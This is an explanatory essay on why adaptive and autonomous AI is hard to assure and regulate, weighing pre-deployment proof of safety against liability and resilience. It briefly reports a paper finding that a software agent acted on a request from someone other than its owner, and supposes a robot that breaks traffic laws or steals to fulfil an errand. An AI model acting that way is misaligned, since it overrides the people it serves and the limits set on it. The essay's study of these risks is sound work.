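# Adaptive and autonomous AI: why it is hard to govern and what evidence of safety to require

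## What adaptivity and autonomy are, and how products are normally shown to be safe

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ from older machines in two ways. They are adaptive, meaning that their behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and autonomous, meaning that they can act without a person deciding each step. Regulators care about both traits because makers of aircraft, medical devices and other hazardous products must show before sale that their products are safe enough. The usual ways of showing this were developed for machines that engineers designed part by part and that people operated.

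Systems vary in how adaptive and how autonomous they are. Some hospitals use software that checks mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, and its maker may occasionally retrain it on new images. A driverless taxi carries passengers through a city. A general-purpose software agent takes a request, such as arranging a team's travel, and works through it using a browser, an email account and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer).

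### Adaptivity and change after release

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) defines AI by its adaptivity and autonomy, which in the government's view create the need for a separate regulatory response. It counts a system as adaptive whether its developers train it "once or continually". In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model, over many examples, until the model's outputs come close to the ones the developers want. So a model that was trained two years ago and has not changed since is still adaptive in the UK sense. The word refers to how the system got its behaviour, which comes from patterns in data that people often cannot easily discern and sometimes includes abilities that the programmers did not foresee.

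Change after release is distinct from adaptivity. It means any change in a system's behaviour after approval or launch, whether through retraining, an update, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or memory stored between uses. A frozen model is adaptive but does not change after release, while ordinary software that receives updates changes after release without being adaptive.

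The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. With learned AI, the designer can test the finished system, and the results apply to the system that flies. The designer may collect flight data and train a better version, but that version must be checked again, which limits how quickly updates can be released. With learning AI, nobody can qualify each version. Evidence of safety would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA still treats this as a research topic, and names active monitoring and recurrent certification as measures that new rules might require.

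Let *f* be the approved version of a system and *U* the procedure by which it learns. If the system is frozen, the developer needs evidence that *f* is safe enough. If it learns in use, *f* becomes *U*(*f*, *D*) after learning from a stream of data *D*, and the developer needs evidence that the result is safe enough for every *D* the system might encounter. According to *What is AI?*, an explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), later adaptation may invalidate assurances that held at deployment, so those assurances would have to cover all future versions under all possible data. The OECD adds that developers can reduce the difficulty somewhat by building automatic tests into the adaptation, for instance to catch bias that develops in a system that was fair when certified.

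Engineers often call a frozen system "locked". The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a reply to the white paper on behalf of British engineering bodies, links locking to determinism, meaning that the same input always yields the same output. But many language models choose each word partly at random, so a locked one can still answer the same question differently each time. Passing a test once therefore shows that such a system can behave well, but estimating how often it does requires repeated runs.

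### Autonomy and automation

Autonomy means choosing and carrying out actions without a person deciding each step. It differs from automation, in which a machine follows steps that someone fixed in advance. A washing machine is automated but not autonomous, even though it runs for an hour with nobody in the room. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguishes the two by whether a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. According to the guide, this ability makes autonomous systems worth having but also makes it hard to be confident in them.

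Autonomy comes in degrees, and the degree depends as much on how the software is used as on the software itself. One of the white paper's examples is a medical triage system that recommends treatments "either to a medical professional or straight to a patient". The program could be identical in both cases. The role of software that reads mammograms can vary too. Innolitics (2025), a firm that republishes US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records, describes one such product, Saige-Dx, as an aid that radiologists use while they read. It marks suspicious spots and scores the case, but clinical decisions must not rest on its output alone. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a British study of a larger role for such software. The study covers 700,000 women at 30 screening sites and tests whether software can replace the second of two human readers.

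An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, an OECD report from February 2026 found around ten competing definitions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* proposes that "AI agent" should mean a single system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, and that "agentic AI" should generally mean several such agents that divide up a task and work on it together for longer, with little supervision. An agent's autonomy varies with its permissions, so the same agent may need its user to approve every email or may be allowed to send hundreds overnight without approval.

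The three systems stand roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Low as a reading aid; higher if it replaces a human reader | In steps: frozen between one retraining and the next |
| Driverless taxi | High, but within one task and a limited area | In steps: the operator sends new software to the fleet |
| Software agent | Set by its permissions; high on long tasks that nobody watches | In steps when the developer replaces the model; continuous if it stores memories of past work |

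### The definition in the EU AI Act

European law uses nearly the same terms to different effect. Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), an AI system runs on machines, has some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

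According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Commission also defines "adaptiveness" more narrowly than British ministers define "adaptivity", limiting it to self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while in use. A mammogram reader whose model is frozen before use is therefore adaptive only in the British sense. It is still an AI system in both places, because the EU distinguishes AI systems by their ability to infer, and the Commission counts learning from data during development as one form of that ability.

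A system must have some autonomy to meet the definition in Article 3(1), but very little is enough. The European Commission excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system still qualifies if a person must type in every input, as long as it produces an output that the person did not specify. The definition therefore covers both the mammogram aid and the driverless taxi, and it provides no way to measure how much they differ in autonomy. The Commission does, however, tell providers to consider the level of autonomy when they plan human oversight.

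Software that runs only on rules written by people, such as a database query or an ordinary spreadsheet, falls outside the EU's definition of AI. Some of the exclusions are debatable. The European Commission excludes a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula, because it learns nothing from data. But the OECD, whose definition the EU text closely follows, uses Deep Blue, the most famous such program, to illustrate how a hand-built AI system can reason. These cases rarely matter in practice, because the Act imposes no duties for most systems that do meet the definition.

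### How a conventional product wins approval

The procedure varies by industry, but the order of steps is much the same everywhere. It begins with a specification, a statement of what the product must do and where. In aviation, engineers write requirements for the whole aircraft, then use them to derive requirements for each system, and then for each item of hardware or software. With automatic brakes, for example, the aircraft must stop within a certain length of runway, so the braking system must deliver a certain pressure, so the control software must open a valve within a set number of milliseconds. An engineer can explain why each requirement follows from the one above it.

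The next step is hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how each part can fail and what would happen if it did. For large passenger aircraft, they sort failures into five classes, from catastrophic to no safety effect, and the class determines how rigorously the designer must check the part. Designers must therefore check brake software far more rigorously than a reading light.

The maker then tests from the lowest level up, checking first the item, then the system and finally the aircraft, each against its own requirements. Because every low-level requirement traces to a higher one, a result on the test bench counts as evidence about the landing.

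Approval applies to a fixed version of a product. Under the AI Act, the maker or an outside body carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if that assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The US takes a similar approach to medical devices. An FDA letter in Innolitics' *Saige-Density (2.5.0)*, an entry on a mammography product, refers the maker to guidance on which changes, including software changes, require a new submission. The FDA (2026) cleared Saige-Dx, another mammography product, on 15 June, six and a half months after receiving the application, although it had already cleared a product of that name the previous August. The 2026 clearance does not include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a plan that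 the regulator approves along with the product and that lists later changes the maker may make without asking again. An FDA clearance letter shows that other mammography software does have one.

Once a product is approved, trained operators use it and supply the judgement that the design leaves out. A pilot, for example, has to know an automatic system's modes, how it works and how it malfunctions. This is why the FAA objects to calling AI a copilot. The term can lead pilots to expect human mistakes from a machine that makes different ones, and it blurs the designer's responsibility.

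If something still goes wrong, the maker or the authorities can recall the product. Under the AI Act, recall includes returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service and disabling its use. Makers and authorities learn when to act from in-service monitoring, which is the collection and reporting of safety data during use.

Learned behaviour disrupts this sequence near its beginning. The FAA observes that conventional techniques assume the designer can explain every aspect of the design. A neural network has thousands of weights that nobody derived from a requirement or can trace back to one. The agency expects its general rules to work for learned AI unchanged. These require that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer keep the effects of failure acceptable. It finds the detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for learned AI, and suggests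 extensive stress testing to fill part of the gap.

### Assurance, verification, validation and distribution shift

Assurance is the gathering of evidence into an argument that justifies confidence in a system, but it is not a guarantee. Dstl divides the evidence into evidence about the process (whether competent people followed sound procedures) and evidence about the product, which comes mostly from tests. It also recommends trying hard to make the system misbehave. Developers who find no unfavourable evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

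The evidence needed grows with risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of a failure, and with exposure, the total hours of operation across all machines. If a fault occurs once in a million hours of operation, one machine running day and night would have it about once in 114 years, while a fleet of 6,000 such machines would have it about once a week.

Verification is checking a product against its specification, and validation is checking it against what its users need. In Dstl's phrasing, the first question is "did we build the thing right?" and the second "did we build the right thing?" A mammogram reader might pass verification by marking the required share of cancers in a reference set of images, and then fail validation because radiologists get so many false alarms that they stop looking at the marks. For a software agent even verification is awkward, since its specification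 may come to little more than doing what the user asks. (Machine learning has a confusing usage of its own, which the AI Act adopts: "validation data" are data for tuning a model during development, and "testing data" are for the independent check before sale.)

Any such check uses a finite set of examples, and Dstl cautions that a good score gives confidence only for data like those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital buys a new type of scanner that produces images with a different grain, a taxi company whose cars learned on American interstates opens on British country roads, or a travel website moves the button that the agent was about to press. Frozen systems are just as exposed to this as others, so a system's error rate may double even though its software is identical to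 the version that passed. The shift can also be hard to notice, because it is difficult to decide whether a given input is close enough to the training data. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data, which produces a new version that has to be tested again.

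## The case for requiring evidence before deployment

The argument that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release starts from the difficulty of checking learned behaviour and has several steps, set out below.

1. Learned behaviour has no full specification, so nobody can test it completely against one.
2. A system that changes after release is no longer the system that the regulator approved.
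3. A system that acts alone removes the person who would have caught its errors and answered for them.
4. Copies of a system act fast and share the same faults.
5. Harm may therefore be large before anyone corrects it.
6. The developer holds most of the knowledge that bears on the risk.
7. So the developer should carry the burden of proof, and should carry it before deployment.

Few systems fit every step of this argument. The point about change doesn't apply to a frozen model, and much of the point about lack of human oversight doesn't apply to a closely supervised one.

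The UK government made a shorter version of this argument in its white paper when it called for a "bespoke regulatory response". It argued that adaptivity can make the intent or logic behind an outcome hard to explain, and that autonomy can make responsibility hard to assign, because some systems decide without a person's express intent or ongoing control. A system with both traits can be hard to explain, predict or control. This matters most when a decision affects someone's health or when people expect reasons they can follow, as with a legal ruling.

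Ministers proposed to begin without new legislation because they feared that onerous laws would hold back innovation. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, including safety and accountability, at their own discretion. Ministers might later add a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that regulators could manage without it. They also refused to assign a risk level to a whole technology or sector, since software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger even in critical infrastructure. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, thought it sensible to regulate uses instead, pointing out that a program that helps legal researchers predict judgments needs different treatment from an identical one whose output is sold to the public as legal advice.

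So one can agree that adaptivity and autonomy are special and still reject a general duty to produce evidence before deployment. The case for a burden of proof depends on how far harm spreads before anyone stops it and on who knows most about the risk, and the white paper's definition of AI does not rest on claims about either. The paper's point about explanation is also weaker than it looks, because the paper concedes that an AI decision may be no harder to explain than a comparable human one.

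### Behaviour without a full specification

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to write down. It attributes the gap to surroundings that are too varied to describe, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. City driving involves all three. Human drivers often cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, although traffic law forbids it, and nobody has a complete list of when this is right. Yet a self-driving car that kept rigidly to the rules might cause a rear-end collision.

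Machine learning lets engineers supply examples of good driving instead of writing rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because the engineers must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never fully stated. They describe a network that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, that probability falls to 26% and the network gives 67% to a road sign, yet there is no faulty line of code for engineers to correct.

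Neural networks lack much of the evidence that engineers expect for conventional critical software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three checks that engineers make on such software. The specification must satisfy the requirements, the finished program must match the specification, and any part of the program that does not come from the requirements must not cause unacceptable harm. The last check normally covers leftover code, such as unused functions in a software library. In a neural network, no individual weight comes from a requirement, so this check has to cover the entire model.

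Testing alone cannot establish that a system is safe when failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give them only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one. Establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, roughly what commercial aircraft need, would therefore take about 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft makers avoid the need for such long tests by examining the design closely enough to be confident that it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand machine learning systems that well.

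The missing specification matters less when someone can score the results. Nobody can write down exactly what every tumour looks like, but biopsies and later scans reveal many of the mistakes made by software that reads mammograms, so its developers can measure its accuracy without specifying the rule it should follow. Similarly, a taxi company can count collisions. It is harder to score a software agent that arranges a team's travel, because a cheap flight with a six-hour stopover may be a success or a failure depending on preferences the user never mentioned.

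Even in medicine, it can be hard to score how well a system performs. AI Clinician, one of the systems that Burton and colleagues examine, advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables from the electronic record to sort each patient into one of 750 states, then recommends doses. Testing it on patients could seriously injure them if its advice were bad, so its developers used records of past treatment to estimate how well its recommendations would have worked. To do so, they had to assume that doctors choose treatments based only on the patient's present state, when in fact doctors also consider the patient's history.

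People have no specification either, which gives some force to the objection that AI systems shouldn't need one. Governments license drivers after a short test, and hospitals accept a doctor's account of her own reasoning, although Burton and colleagues suspect that such accounts may often be rationalisations after the fact. But a driving examiner relies on a great deal of background knowledge about people, such as that a learner who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Nobody can assume the same consistency in a network that may recognise a pedestrian in one frame and mistake the same pedestrian for a road sign in the next.

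### Change after approval

A changed system is, almost by definition, not the one that the regulator approved. If the system changes in steps, as the mammogram reader and the taxi do, the company can repeat its tests on each new version. Retesting costs money, and a series of small changes may erode safety, but each version is a fixed system that the old procedure can test.

Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder to approve in advance. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines a ninety-floor tower with sixteen lifts whose control software learns from the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep idle lifts there, and afterwards it should stop doing so. The software learns by trial and error, so a designer could not remove its mistakes without also removing the learning. Even a proof that waiting times will eventually approach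 the best possible would not rule out days with long waits before then. Freezing the software at approval would defeat its purpose, so an approval would have to set a limit on how bad its mistakes may be.

Even a frozen system can cause distribution shift by changing its surroundings. Burton and colleagues expect people to behave differently once highly automated vehicles are common. If pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always stop, for example, more of them may step into the road. Tests done before the launch would then no longer reflect how pedestrians behave.

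### Removing the person who catches errors

A person in charge of a machine can catch its errors and can be held accountable for them. Someone can fill one of these roles without the other, and the evidence on each is different.

According to Matthias, supervision fails when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or when it handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would be pointless, since a clinic with an expert would not need the program. He also points out that an autonomous agent works out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only much later.

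But having a person review a system's output is only a limited safeguard. Burton and colleagues describe a dilemma for any system that only gives advice. The advice adds little if a doctor forms her own opinion first, but if she accepts it without question, the machine has in effect made the decision. A mammogram aid could therefore have more autonomy in a busy clinic than its label allows. Operators who compensate for a system's uncertainty can also absorb the blame for outputs they did not create, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI. For example, a hospital could hold a radiologist responsible for an error in one of the hundred scans she signed off in a session, even if she had no fair chance of noticing it.

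### The responsibility gap

Matthias went further, arguing that nobody can justly be blamed for what some machines do. People are responsible only for what they control, he argues, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A machine that learns in use has no equivalent manual, because its surroundings have partly shaped what it does.

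Suppose a lift that learns from experience leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner was even less able to. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

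Burton and colleagues argue that an opaque system in unpredictable surroundings is enough to create a responsibility gap, even if the system does not keep learning, because its makers lack both control over the outcome and knowledge of it. They treat compensation separately from moral blame, and use "liability gap" for the risk that the victim bears the loss. In English law, an employer generally pays when an employee negligently injures someone at work. Software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so a company that replaces the employee with software may escape that liability unless a statute provides otherwise.

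The main philosophical reply is that people who choose to deploy a system remain answerable for what it does. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) rejects the claim that commanders who deploy autonomous weapons have too little control to be responsible. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) makes a similar case about programmers, who still control when and how a weapon learns. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage", arguing that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, so people cannot pass theirs to it. On this view, designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they place the system, and operators for the checks they are supposed to make.

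*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls the two camps fatalists, who think that the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think that existing institutions can cope with it. Much of their disagreement is about whether blame requires foreseeing the particular error or only the risk. Matthias requires the former. In his view, knowing that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum would not help, because it does not guarantee how any one lift will perform. This seems too strict. The owner of a dangerous dog is to blame when it bites, even if she could not have predicted whom it would bite or when. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warning of the dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point, although it is the main one for a regulator.

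Such gaps also occur outside AI. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an accident whose culprit has died, and Matthias mentions a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that is lost in a sandstorm through no fault of its operator. Society already has ways to share such losses, including insurance.

The reply works less well when many people contribute to an outcome. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a software agent's actions may depend on the standing instructions in its system prompt, the user's request, the text the model generates, the results of its tools and the actions of other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that people around an agent tend to treat its owner as responsible, but the agent does not reliably behave as if it were accountable to that owner. In one of the paper's cases, the request came from someone other than the owner. Each of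 these people may bear some responsibility, but the victim may still be unable to show who is responsible for what.

There is reason to demand evidence whichever camp is right. If nobody can justly be blamed for a harm afterwards, society has all the more reason to prevent it. If deployers are to blame for taking unreasonable risks, they need to find out how large the risks are before they take them. A deflationist could instead let companies gather as much evidence as they think prudent and make them pay when they are wrong. Whether that is good enough depends largely on how much damage a fault can do before anyone stops it.

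### Copies, speed and the size of the harm

The number of harmful events before a correction is roughly *N* × *r* × *T*, where *N* is the number of copies in use, *r* is the rate at which each copy causes harm, and *T* is the time until somebody notices and stops it. Software is easy to copy, so *N* can be very large, and fast operation raises *r*. Autonomy tends to lengthen *T*. Technology's Legal Edge (2022), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that an earlier British policy paper treated weak oversight as a risk because a system might do damage before anyone noticed.

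An agent might attach the wrong file to one email in a thousand. If 10,000 copies each send a hundred emails a day and the fault takes three days to discover, they will send about 3,000 wrong files. A clerk with the same error rate and workload would send one every ten days.

This comparison is a little unfair, because 10,000 equally careless clerks would also send 3,000 wrong files in three days. A shared fault makes errors happen together, without raising the average number. The clerks would make mistakes at different times and for different reasons, whereas a redesigned website might cause every copy of the agent to make mistakes on the same morning. The agent's worst day is therefore much worse than the clerks', and the worst day matters most to a hospital or bank that has to cope with the results.

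Conventional engineered systems can share faults even when they do not learn. Bloomfield and Rushby count the crashes involving MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, among the serious failures of recent engineering, and the FAA grounded the whole fleet in 2019. They also describe an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, and the taxi then dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor initial response probably contributed. Suspending a whole fleet after one accident makes more sense than suspending all human drivers would, because the other cars in the fleet run the same software.

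A repair can spread to every copy of a system as easily as a fault can, which is the best answer to the claim that harm will be large before anyone corrects the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which, on plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if it keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This answer works best when early failures are small. A self-driving taxi company can start with a few dozen cars in one district and learn from minor collisions, but a developer that gives a new agent to millions of users on the same day has no such chance to learn from small failures first. Some harms, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, also leave no chance to try again.

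### How the argument applies to the three systems

| Step in the argument | Mammogram reader | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full specification | Moderate: later diagnoses provide a score | Strong in city traffic | Very strong: a short request may be all there is |
| Change after approval | Moderate: the maker can repeat its tests | Moderate: the operator can repeat its tests | Strong if it stores memories |
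| No person to catch errors | Weak for an aid; stronger if it replaces a reader | Strong | Depends on its permissions |
| Fast copies with shared faults | Shared but slow | Shared across the fleet | Shared and fast |
| Developer knows most | Partly: hospitals know their scanners and patients | Strong if the developer also runs the fleet | Partly: users choose the tasks and permissions |

The mammogram aid is adaptive but has very little autonomy, so most of the uncertainty concerns how accurate the software is and how much radiologists rely on it. Harm can still build up. A missed cancer may be discovered only months or years later, which makes *T* long even though the software never acts by itself. The radiologist's presence also doesn't remove every gap in liability. Burton and colleagues observe that a doctor who reasonably relies on bad advice is not negligent, so the patient may have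 no claim against the doctor.

The reverse case is a warehouse robot that plans its own routes using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Nobody approves each movement, and a mistake in the rules may affect every robot in the building. But engineers can inspect the rules, trace a bad decision to one of them and correct that rule, as Matthias says of older AI programs that store their knowledge as explicit symbols. Autonomy alone is therefore a reason to ask for more of the conventional evidence, while adaptivity alone is a reason to ask for new kinds. The new kinds are less urgent if a competent person checks the output before it can cause harm. The driverless taxi and an agent that works overnight with access to a company's email need both kinds of evidence.

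### Affirmative safety and the burden of proof

Developers have the model, the training data and the results of their own tests, while outsiders mostly see outputs. That is a good reason to ask developers for the evidence, since they can usually produce it most easily, but they may not have it yet. A developer may know far more than the regulator about a neural network and still be unable to say why it behaves as it does. Others also hold some of the relevant facts. A hospital, for example, knows when it has bought a new scanner.

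*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a regulator could list categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each. The developer would then bear the burden of proving that its activities keep each risk below that level. The paper's illustrative levels are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings or development, and from the company's practices, including its security and emergency plans.

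Regulators in other industries require evidence of safety before deployment. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to show that serious damage to the core would occur less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues point out that the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

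A regulator can require a developer to show that a product is safe before release, or it can allow the release unless the regulator can show that the product is dangerous. The two rules give the same result when the evidence is clear, but differ when it is inconclusive. Suppose a software agent is allowed to take a harmful action in at most one task in 10,000, and it completes 1,000 representative tasks without causing harm. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 3 in 1,000, so the test doesn't show whether the agent meets the limit. If the regulator has the burden of proof, the developer may release the agent. If the developer has the burden, it must wait until the agent has completed about 30,000 representative tasks without causing harm. Tests of learned systems are often inconclusive in this way, so the choice of rule decides more cases than it would for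 bridges, whose strength engineers can calculate.

Wasil and colleagues support the stricter rule by citing the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The seals in the rocket boosters had eroded unexpectedly on earlier flights. Feynman argued that the success of those flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

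One difficulty with the proposal is that its thresholds don't specify a time period, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year is a very different risk from the same chance per model. The risk is also harder to estimate than in nuclear engineering, where engineers can work from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system escaping human control. Wasil and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps that engineers must close before the assurance of such systems matches that of conventional ones. If learned behaviour is as hard to check as the proposal's supporters claim, developers may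 be unable to prove that their systems are safe, in which case requiring proof would amount to a ban.

A ban may be the right result for a system that might cause a catastrophe, but it would be a poor one for software that reads mammograms and finds cancers radiologists miss. Wasil and colleagues limit their proposal to advanced systems that pose risks to society as a whole, and regulators told the UK government that a risk assessment should also count the benefits lost by not using AI. A sensible threshold for the mammogram software would therefore compare it with the radiologists it assists or replaces. An absolute limit on missed cancers might rule out both the software and the radiologists.

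A developer that cannot show that its system is safe for one use can ask permission for a more limited one. Burton and colleagues describe how carmakers confine automated driving to well-mapped districts or certain stretches of road, and keep a safety driver in the car during tests. These limits make the vehicles less useful, but the companies can relax them as evidence accumulates. The maker of a software agent could require a person's approval for every payment until it has shown that the agent can pay safely without one. If the burden of proof lay with the regulator, the agent could make payments without approval from the first day, and the regulator would need evidence of danger to stop it.

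## The case for existing law, liability and correction after harm

Some critics accept that learned behaviour is hard to check but still oppose a general duty to prove safety before release. They think a program's danger depends on how people use it, and that existing law already covers most dangerous uses. They also doubt that anyone can learn much about the risks of a new technology before people use it. So they would let most products go on sale, make companies pay for the harm they cause, and prepare society to limit the damage.

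### Rules for uses instead of technical traits

The UK government took this view of risk when it left AI to existing regulators. Medical regulators already understand breast screening, and transport regulators understand roads. Negligence law applies to a company whether or not software makes its decisions.

A definition based on adaptivity and autonomy also covers a lot of harmless software. A spam filter, for example, learns from data which messages people don't want and moves them out of the inbox without human approval. But the definition misses dangerous software that doesn't learn from data, such as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

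Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by two computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly criticises laws that label whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. An insurer may use AI to decide claims or just to read scanned forms, and the risk may differ more between those two tasks than between insurance and other fields. The essay also criticises laws that treat a decision as either fully automated or not. Suppose one company's staff check a sample of its software's decisions and can reverse any of them, while a rival's staff check nothing. If the law treats both as fully automated, it gives the rival no reason to start checking.

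Narayanan and Kapoor add that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot reduce risks that depend on where others deploy it, because the developer cannot know all those settings in advance. Evidence that a regulator demands before deployment may therefore measure the wrong things. Demanding it may also favour large firms. The software agent in the previous section's example needed about 30,000 harmless test tasks to meet its limit. If each task cost $10 to run and check, testing would cost $300,000. A giant company could easily afford that, but a firm of five people might not.

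Sector rules suit the mammogram reader and the driverless taxi, but they suit the software agent less well because it belongs to no single sector. The same agent may book flights and change the settings on a hospital's computers. If it has a fault that affects every kind of work it does, each regulator sees only the incidents in its own field, and perhaps none of them has authority over the developer, who alone can repair the fault.

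### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will probably spread through society as earlier technologies did. They expect delays like those in factories, which took a long time to benefit from electricity because they had to reorganise around it.

Slow adoption is also their main reason for expecting companies to discover dangerous behaviour early. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would let such a machine make important decisions, because organisations first require a system to prove reliable in less critical work. If they are right, evidence of safety accumulates through use, and the state has less need to demand it beforehand.

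That may be too optimistic about organisations. The same essay mentions a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law and was evidently released without adequate testing. Organisations in a hurry can skip the cautious early stages, and a regulator would be most useful in those cases.

The essay also gives reason to doubt numerical risk limits like those Wasil and colleagues proposed. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and poker players can calculate it from the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for AI catastrophes, so forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They think a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

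Kapoor and Narayanan conclude, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, that methods applied before harm are poorly suited to AI. They prefer liability to these methods, although causes can be hard to establish and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They favor resilience most, meaning a society's capacity to keep working after a shock. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they illustrate it with the history of computer worms. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to the internet. Similarly, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

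Under the tests in the 2026 essay, a government needs stronger justification when it acts on harm that has not yet occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. These tests count heavily against an emergency ban on a model that criminals might misuse, but much less against a law requiring evidence that a driverless taxi will not run people over. A legislature could pass such a law in the ordinary way, and the taxi company would be directly responsible for any accidents.

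Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers. They also accept that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly oppose licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing them, arguing that these measures would gain only a few months before others caught up and would leave many products dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses.

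Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also argue for changing institutions. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask what is holding back drug testing by computer simulation, and how to rethink the regulatory institutions themselves. More generally, they call for serious institutional reform and a central role for resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

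A serious problem with Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative, resilience, is that governments may neglect it. They call the US government's record underwhelming, since resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They also concede that teenagers brought down leading websites in the internet's early years and that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. A government that abandoned checks before release in favour of resilience, and then failed to fund resilience, would have neither safeguard.

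### The cost of waiting

Requiring evidence also takes time, and people may die while they wait for a safer product. The best-known calculation of such deaths is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They compared selling self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of their scenarios for the United States.

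| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars first go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
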